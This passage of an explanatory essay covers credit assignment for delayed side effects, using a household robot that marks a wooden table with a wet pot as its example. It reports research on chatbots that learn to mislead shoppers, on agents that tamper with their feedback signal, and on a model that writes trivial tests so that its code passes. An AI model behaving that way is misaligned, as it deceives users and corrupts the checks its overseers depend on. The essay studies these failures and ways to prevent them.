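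Simulation can find the responsible action from a single complaint if the model already predicts that a wet pot will mark the wood. The robot could then have foreseen the ring, and it learns from the complaint that the owner minds. It still has to identify the ring as the subject of the complaint, because the simulated futures also differ in which towels are folded and which floors are clean.

A language model seems best suited to tracing a new kind of damage, since its knowledge doesn't come from the robot's own experience. It would need a written record that the pot was wet and the table was wooden, and some indication of what the press was about. The RICL experiments didn't test any of this. Their agents learned from rewards for completing a task in worlds with a handful of possible actions.

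### Innocent actions that look guilty

Suppose guests come on 20 per cent of evenings. The robot lays out cloth napkins on 90 per cent of those evenings and on 5 per cent of the others. Some guests leave rings on the table with wet glasses, and nothing else causes rings. The napkins are harmless, but the robot lays them out on 90 per cent of the evenings that leave rings, compared with 22 per cent of all evenings. The coefficient for laying out napkins would therefore be 1 − 0.22/0.90 = 0.76.

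Hindsight credit assignment avoids this mistake if the state includes the guests. On evenings with guests, the probability of napkins is 0.90 with or without a ring, so the coefficient is 0. The mistake returns if the policy reacts to the guests but the model that estimates h uses a state description that omits them. A designer might well shorten the description to make h easier to learn from a few complaints.

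*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with outside influences that become apparent only later. The agent learns a summary of what happened after its action, which must not reveal the action itself. It then compares the actual outcome with the one predicted from the summary. If the summary includes a guest leaving a wet glass on the table, the predicted outcome is already −1, so the agent doesn't blame the napkins. The agent must also learn this summary from experience, so the summary doesn't help with the first ring.

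The simulator used by Li and colleagues can cause harmless actions to receive blame for chance outcomes. Suppose a guest leaves a wet glass on half of the evenings with guests, including tonight. Replacing any of the robot's earlier actions changes the state, so the simulator randomly determines again whether a guest leaves a wet glass. The average outcome rises from −1 to −0.5, and the method divides the difference among those harmless actions. On evenings when nobody leaves a glass, it divides the same amount of credit among them, so the errors cancel over many evenings. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) describes the general difficulty that an agent often has to assign credit from one run, although the same actions could have led to other outcomes by chance.

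A language model could make the opposite mistake. If the record includes a wet pot on the table but not the glass, the pot is the obvious explanation, even if the robot had put a cloth under it.

### When the model of the world is wrong

Hindsight credit assignment has an advantage here because it only has to infer a past action from an outcome, not predict what an action will do. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is often easier than modelling the whole environment. The other methods depend on a simulator or on a language model's predictions.

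If the simulator leaves out water marks, Krakovna and colleagues' comparison gives every action zero blame, which at least does no harm. The robot could also notice that none of its simulations reproduces the mark on the table and conclude that its model is incomplete.

The Shapley method would do worse with the same simulator. It takes the complaint from the record, so the real outcome is −1. Once a replaced action changes the state, the simulator generates the rest of the run, and it doesn't model rings or complaints about them. Replacing a single towel action then appears to prevent the ring as well as replacing the pot action does. If every replacement changes the state permanently, each of the 1,201 actions gets an equal share of the blame, −1/1,201, the same as in a uniform credit window. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator the agent can reset.

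Errors are harder to detect with a language model because its explanations can be convincing even when they are wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, says that scores of this kind describe the model's own view of a step's contribution unless someone checks them by restoring the earlier situation and trying a different action. The survey adds that the result depends on which default action replaces the original. An agent working on files can restore the situation if it has kept copies. A household robot can pick the pot up again, but this doesn't fully restore the situation because the pot has already left a ring on the table.

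## Asking people which action was at fault, or showing them consequences first

With the methods above, a robot has to infer that the complaint is about a ring and not about towels. The owner of the marked table already knows this, so the robot could ask. If the owner blames the wet pot, the complaint becomes attributed feedback, and the robot assigns the whole signal to one kind of action. With the earlier step size of 0.1, one complaint then lowers the predicted approval for putting a wet pot on the table by 0.1, which is 1,800 times the change from an anonymous press spread over half an hour.

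The owner may also blame a harmless action, which then receives the full disapproval signal. Repetition won't correct the mistake if the owner makes it every time.

### Marking a replay

The robot could play back a recording and let the owner point out where things went wrong. Watching 20 minutes at ten times normal speed takes two minutes. If the side effect is a permanent mark, such as a ring on a table, the owner can find when it appeared more quickly by checking still pictures. The owner looks at a picture from the middle of the period, then at an earlier one if the ring is already there or a later one if it isn't, and keeps halving the remaining period. Finding the right second among 1,201 takes at most 11 pictures, and finding it among the 144,000 seconds of housework from Monday to Friday takes at most 18.

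But this search finds the second in which the ring became visible, 300 seconds after the robot put down the pot. It removes the noticing latency and the reaction time but not the effect latency, and by then the robot was busy with something else. The recording still helps, because it shows what stood on that spot beforehand, but the owner has to make the connection. (The pictures also have to come from a fixed camera, since the robot's own camera shows the table only while the robot is in the room.)

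### Explaining in words

An owner who has made the connection can just say so, and a language model can turn the sentence into training data. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task with its current policy.
2. A person watches and writes a comment.
3. A language model reads the comment, the list of states the agent passed through and the positions of nearby landmarks. It decides whether the comment judges what happened or suggests something else, then labels the relevant states good or bad.
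4. The agent updates its model of the reward from these labels and improves its policy.

In the main test, 26 people coached agents on a small grid. Each agent had to follow a target path that only the people could see. Each attempt lasted ten moves, and each agent received four comments. Afterwards, 25.5 per cent of the agents followed the path exactly, compared with 25 per cent of agents that received the correct label for every state they visited. No agent succeeded when it learned from a correct score for the whole attempt, a person's choice between two attempts, or a system that measured only how positive a comment sounded.

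So knowing which steps were wrong helped a great deal, even though the language model labelled only 70.6 per cent of states correctly. That accuracy depended on giving the people writing comments a short list of instructions. Without the instructions, people mentioned things the language model had no access to or compared the attempt with earlier ones, and no agent learned the exact path. A newer language model reduced the agents' remaining errors by 23 to 30 per cent, and today's models would probably do even better.

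Comments can also recommend something the agent has never tried. After one comment, agents made 42 per cent fewer errors, a bigger improvement than correct labels produced, because people told them where to go next. If a robot had never tried the metal rack, for example, its owner could help by saying "use the rack".

For a simulated robot arm, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues added a time stamp to the video so that people could write comments such as "The movement from frame 4 to 8 is wrong." This is close to marking a replay, and ten comments raised the arm's reward by 40 per cent. However, neither these people nor those coaching the grid agents had to work out what had caused some later damage, because the arm's mistakes were visible in the frames where it made them and the coaches knew the correct path.

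The instructions also told people not to refer to earlier attempts, because the language model received only the latest one. A complaint about a ring is nearly always about an earlier episode, so the designer would also have to give the model the robot's older records.

### Asking about a named action

The robot can ask whether a particular action is acceptable instead of waiting for a comment. An owner won't answer many such questions, so the robot has to choose them well. Anand and Saisubramanian's method, adaptive feedback selection, chooses both the situations to ask about and the form of the question.

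The robot first groups states that share relevant features, such as "vase on carpet" and "vase on hard floor". In each round it asks about at least one state from every group, and about more states from groups where the latest answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks the format f with the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f × C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, and C(f) is the effort this takes. V_f measures how far the robot's predictions still differed from the answers after it last used the format, so a format scores higher if the robot has learned well from it. The last term raises the score of formats the robot has rarely used. In it, t is the round number, n_f is the number of times the person has answered in format f, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

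The person might approve or reject an action, say how severe its side effect is, pick the safer of two actions, demonstrate a safe one, or correct the robot while it works. In four simulated tasks, choosing among such formats avoided side effects at least as well as the alternatives, which included always using the least demanding format or the one the person was most likely to answer. Avoiding damage made the work slower. In a city navigation task, the cost of reaching the goal averaged 49, versus 36 for a robot that ignored side effects.

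When the robot used only one format, it needed the fewest answers to learn from corrections and more to learn from approval. But by the time the owner finds a ring, it is too late for a correction, so the robot has to ask about named actions instead, which is one of the slower formats.

Asking about kinds of action instead of individual decisions would at least keep the list short. The half-hour in the earlier example contained 1,800 decisions but only four kinds of action, so four questions would cover them all.

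The answer can also depend on when the robot asks. An owner who doesn't know that water marks wood will approve of putting a wet pot on the table, but may object after seeing the first ring. Anand and Saisubramanian used a program to supply the answers, so their experiments don't cover owners who change their minds. A robot in a real house would need to ask again after a complaint and replace the approval it had recorded with the new answer.

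### How well people assign blame across a delay

People's marks, comments and answers are only as accurate as their understanding of which action caused which outcome. Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026), in *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, tested this understanding with a game. On each of 336 rounds, 142 people chose between two of eight shapes. Four shapes paid out immediately and the other four paid out two rounds later. The payments could be negative and drifted over time. Everyone received an explanation of the delay beforehand.

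Each person played two sessions. In one, the screen showed a single total for everything due in that round. In the other, it showed the immediate and delayed payments in separate boxes. In the first session, people who saw separate boxes chose the better shape 71 per cent of the time and people who saw totals chose it 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the second session, the two groups were about equal, at 64 and 65 per cent. People who had started with separate boxes seem to have carried over some of what they learned.

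The researchers also looked at what people did when a delayed shape came up again three rounds after they had chosen it. With totals, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose it again if the total two rounds after their choice, which included the shape's payment, had been positive. But they were also about 12 points more likely to do so if the total in the round of the choice had been positive, although that total could not include the payment. With separate boxes, the effects were roughly 25 points for the outcome two rounds after the choice and 9 for the outcome in the round of the choice.

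When people saw only totals, an eligibility trace described their choices better than a model that credited just the current choice and the one from two rounds before. So people who knew the exact delay still spread credit to neighbouring choices, much as COACH does.

Telling people exactly which choice produced which result doesn't remove the problem either. *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback* (Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich, 2026) describes a game in which every choice earned points in two parts. Players saw one part immediately and the other after their next choice. Both parts counted equally towards their pay, which everyone received at the end, so players had no reason to prefer early points.

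Players nevertheless gave the immediate part 2.4 times as much weight as the delayed part in one version of the game and 1.4 times as much in another. In the first version, they picked the better option 88 per cent of the time when its immediate part was larger, but only 53 per cent when its delayed part was. The bias grew with practice. It also appeared in 57 people who began by watching someone else's choices, which is closer to an owner watching a robot. About a third of the players showed no clear bias.

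An owner judging where the robot should put pots also has to weigh two results, a clear stove now and a ring on the table later. If people show this bias at home, the owner will give the ring too little weight. But a ring on a favourite table is more memorable than a few points in a game, and Cotet and colleagues tested a delay of only one round.

*Credit Assignment* compares people with learning algorithms in a navigation task where feedback came only at the end of a sequence of decisions. The model that matched people most closely gave equal credit to every decision, as a uniform credit window does. Models that passed value back from one state to the next, as value functions do, learned more slowly than people at first but eventually outperformed them. None of the models fully explained how people learned. People explored less than the models and used their own strategies, based on what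 the task looked like.

These experiments probably underestimate how well people would trace damaged wood to a wet pot. Participants couldn't tell by looking at a purple shape that its reward would come two rounds later, whereas most adults have some idea of what water does to wood. The results may apply better to side effects with unfamiliar causes, such as a cleaning product that slowly clouds a varnish. In those cases the owner has little but timing to go on, and is likely to blame whatever happened recently or spread the blame across everything that happened.

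### Showing the outcome before the judgement

A designer can avoid this problem by showing people the consequences before they judge. Waiting for the real consequences would mean accepting the damage, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate them in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). The paper applies the method to chatbots that advise shoppers, where a misleading answer pleases the customer at first but disappoints them once the product arrives.

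Each customer needs one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products whose details only the chatbot knows. Training goes as follows:

1. A simulated customer, played by a large language model, talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. After each conversation, the customer decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A world model, which is another use of a language model, simulates the outcome and reveals whether the product has the feature.
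4. The customer says which shop's service was better.
5. The chatbot learns from about 10,000 such comparisons.

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, leaves out the third step. The judgements then depend on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. With the third step, the outcome comes from a world model that the conversation doesn't influence. Even if that model makes mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about them.

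Liang and colleagues measured how well customers actually did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The table gives results for one of the two small language models they trained. Satisfaction is measured from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
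|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced a chatbot that customers loved but that usually led them to buy the wrong thing. The third row suggests that a weaker world model does only slightly worse.

They then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who each made one imaginary purchase. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with simulated outcomes.

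| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most relevant to side effects. People's immediate ratings didn't differ between the chatbot that misled them and the one that didn't, and a difference appeared only when they learned what they had bought. They learned this within the same five-minute session, though, and spent no real money. The chatbots had learned from simulated customers rather than people. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer's preference between the two shops always matched that of the majority of 30 people.

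A household robot could use the same procedure before it handles a real pot. It would show the owner a simulation of itself putting the pot on the table, then the table 20 minutes later, and ask for a judgement. The owner wouldn't have to foresee the ring, notice it in time or remember what caused it. The robot could attribute the judgement to the right action because it chose what to simulate.

The simulation has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, the difference it shows between two policies is off by at most

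γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With one step a second, γ = 0.999 and rewards between −1 and 0, this limit is about 300 after 20 minutes and falls below 1 only after nearly two hours. The formula allows for the worst possible reward at every later step, so the real error would usually be far smaller. But a simulation that stops before the ring appears would still hide it completely, as a short rollout does in an impact measure.

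### When the simulation leaves out the ring

A longer simulation doesn't help if the world model knows nothing about water marks. Suppose the table is slightly more convenient than the rack, which is worth 0.1 to the owner, and a ring costs them 1. The proof by Liang and colleagues uses a standard model of human choice, in which the probability of preferring the table is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in value))

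and β describes how consistently the person chooses. With β = 5, an owner who sees the ring prefers the table in about 1 per cent of comparisons, since the difference is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. An owner who sees a clean table prefers it in 62 per cent. Asking more often only makes the robot surer of the wrong answer.

The argument that errors in the world model are harmless shows only that the AI has no incentive to exploit them by deceiving people. It doesn't cover a robot that puts wet pots on a table, because the robot isn't deceiving anyone. Also, an error that is the same in every simulation doesn't average out.

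The simulation might even make the owner's judgment worse. An owner who judges by foresight may have a vague worry about wet pots and wood, and a simulation that shows the table unmarked for 20 minutes would dispel that worry. No experiment in the paper tests this, but one of its examples shows how a chatbot can learn bad habits from an incomplete outcome.

In that example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot, trained with simulated outcomes, said only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. During training, customers had learned whether the product they bought met their needs, but nothing about the products they turned down. They had no reason to complain about spending an unnecessary $180, so training gave the chatbot no incentive to mention the cheaper model. On the paper's measure of benefit, the purchase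 scores 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1.

Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on fuller outcomes, which brought satisfaction and actual benefit closer together. They could do this because they had written the complete list of product features themselves, but nobody has such a list for everything a robot might do to a house.

### Approval that ignores outcomes on purpose

Other researchers want approval to depend only on foresight, not on real outcomes. They worry that an agent rewarded for good outcomes may learn to tamper with whatever reports them, for instance by covering a ring with a cloth.

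Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use two safeguards. The agent considers only the approval for its next action, as TAMER does, so it gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. It also draws two actions independently from its policy at each step, carries out one of them, and asks for approval of the other. With a as the action it takes, k as the action it asks about and d as the answer, the update is

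θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s)

If action a corrupts the feedback by adding a fixed amount to every answer, that amount does not depend on k. It raises the probability of some actions on one occasion and of others on the next, and its effects cancel out on average.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples. The simulation recorded the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move. An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered with the blocks in 78 per cent of episodes. Short-sighted approval without separate questions reduced this to 18 per cent, and adding the separate questions reduced it to 6 per cent, the same rate as for an agent whose rewards were out of reach.

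A late complaint about a ring would cancel out in the same way. If the owner presses "bad" while the robot is asking about towels or sweeping, the press adds −1 to whichever question is open. On average this leaves the robot's rating of towels unchanged, which is an improvement on TAMER, but it also leaves the rating of wet pots unchanged.

The method therefore depends on the owner's answer when the robot asks about the pot. Uesato and colleagues assume that the person knows the environment well enough to approve the actions that are best in the long run. TAMER makes a similar assumption, that the trainer is attentive. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, approval came from a neural network trained beforehand on the true rewards, so the results show how well the method prevents tampering when the approver's foresight is excellent, not when it is poor.

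Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make the exclusion of outcomes an explicit rule. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In each state the agent picks the action with the highest sum of two rewards:

π(s) = argmax_a [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)]

Each action's score is the sum of its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This estimate must not depend on observing what the action led to. The sum excludes later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to influence them.

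In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as judged by tests it hadn't seen. Farquhar and colleagues also found that when approval depended on outcomes, such schemes could return even though the agent was still short-sighted.

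The rule limits what the overseer can know but not how long they can take. Approval can draw on prediction markets or entire research projects. An owner could spend a week reading about furniture care before judging the pot, but isn't allowed to look at the table.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will miss good strategies that people don't understand. They don't recommend MONA for present systems, whose risks they consider limited. They designed it for AI with strongly superhuman abilities, whose unnoticed schemes could do serious harm.

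MONA targets schemes that take several steps. It doesn't prevent a single undesirable action from receiving high approval when nobody foresaw its side effects. If the owner sees nothing wrong with putting a wet pot on a wooden table, the robot will do it every evening. The ring the pot leaves is the only evidence against the action, and the rule excludes that evidence. Simulated outcomes might be allowed, since they aren't observations of what the robot did, but they would show the ring only if the world model already included that effect.

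An owner who sees the ring may still work out that the pot caused it and disapprove the next time the robot asks about a pot. This doesn't give the robot an incentive to hide rings, because it never considers future approval when it acts. But at least one table has to be marked first, and the owner has to do all the credit assignment.
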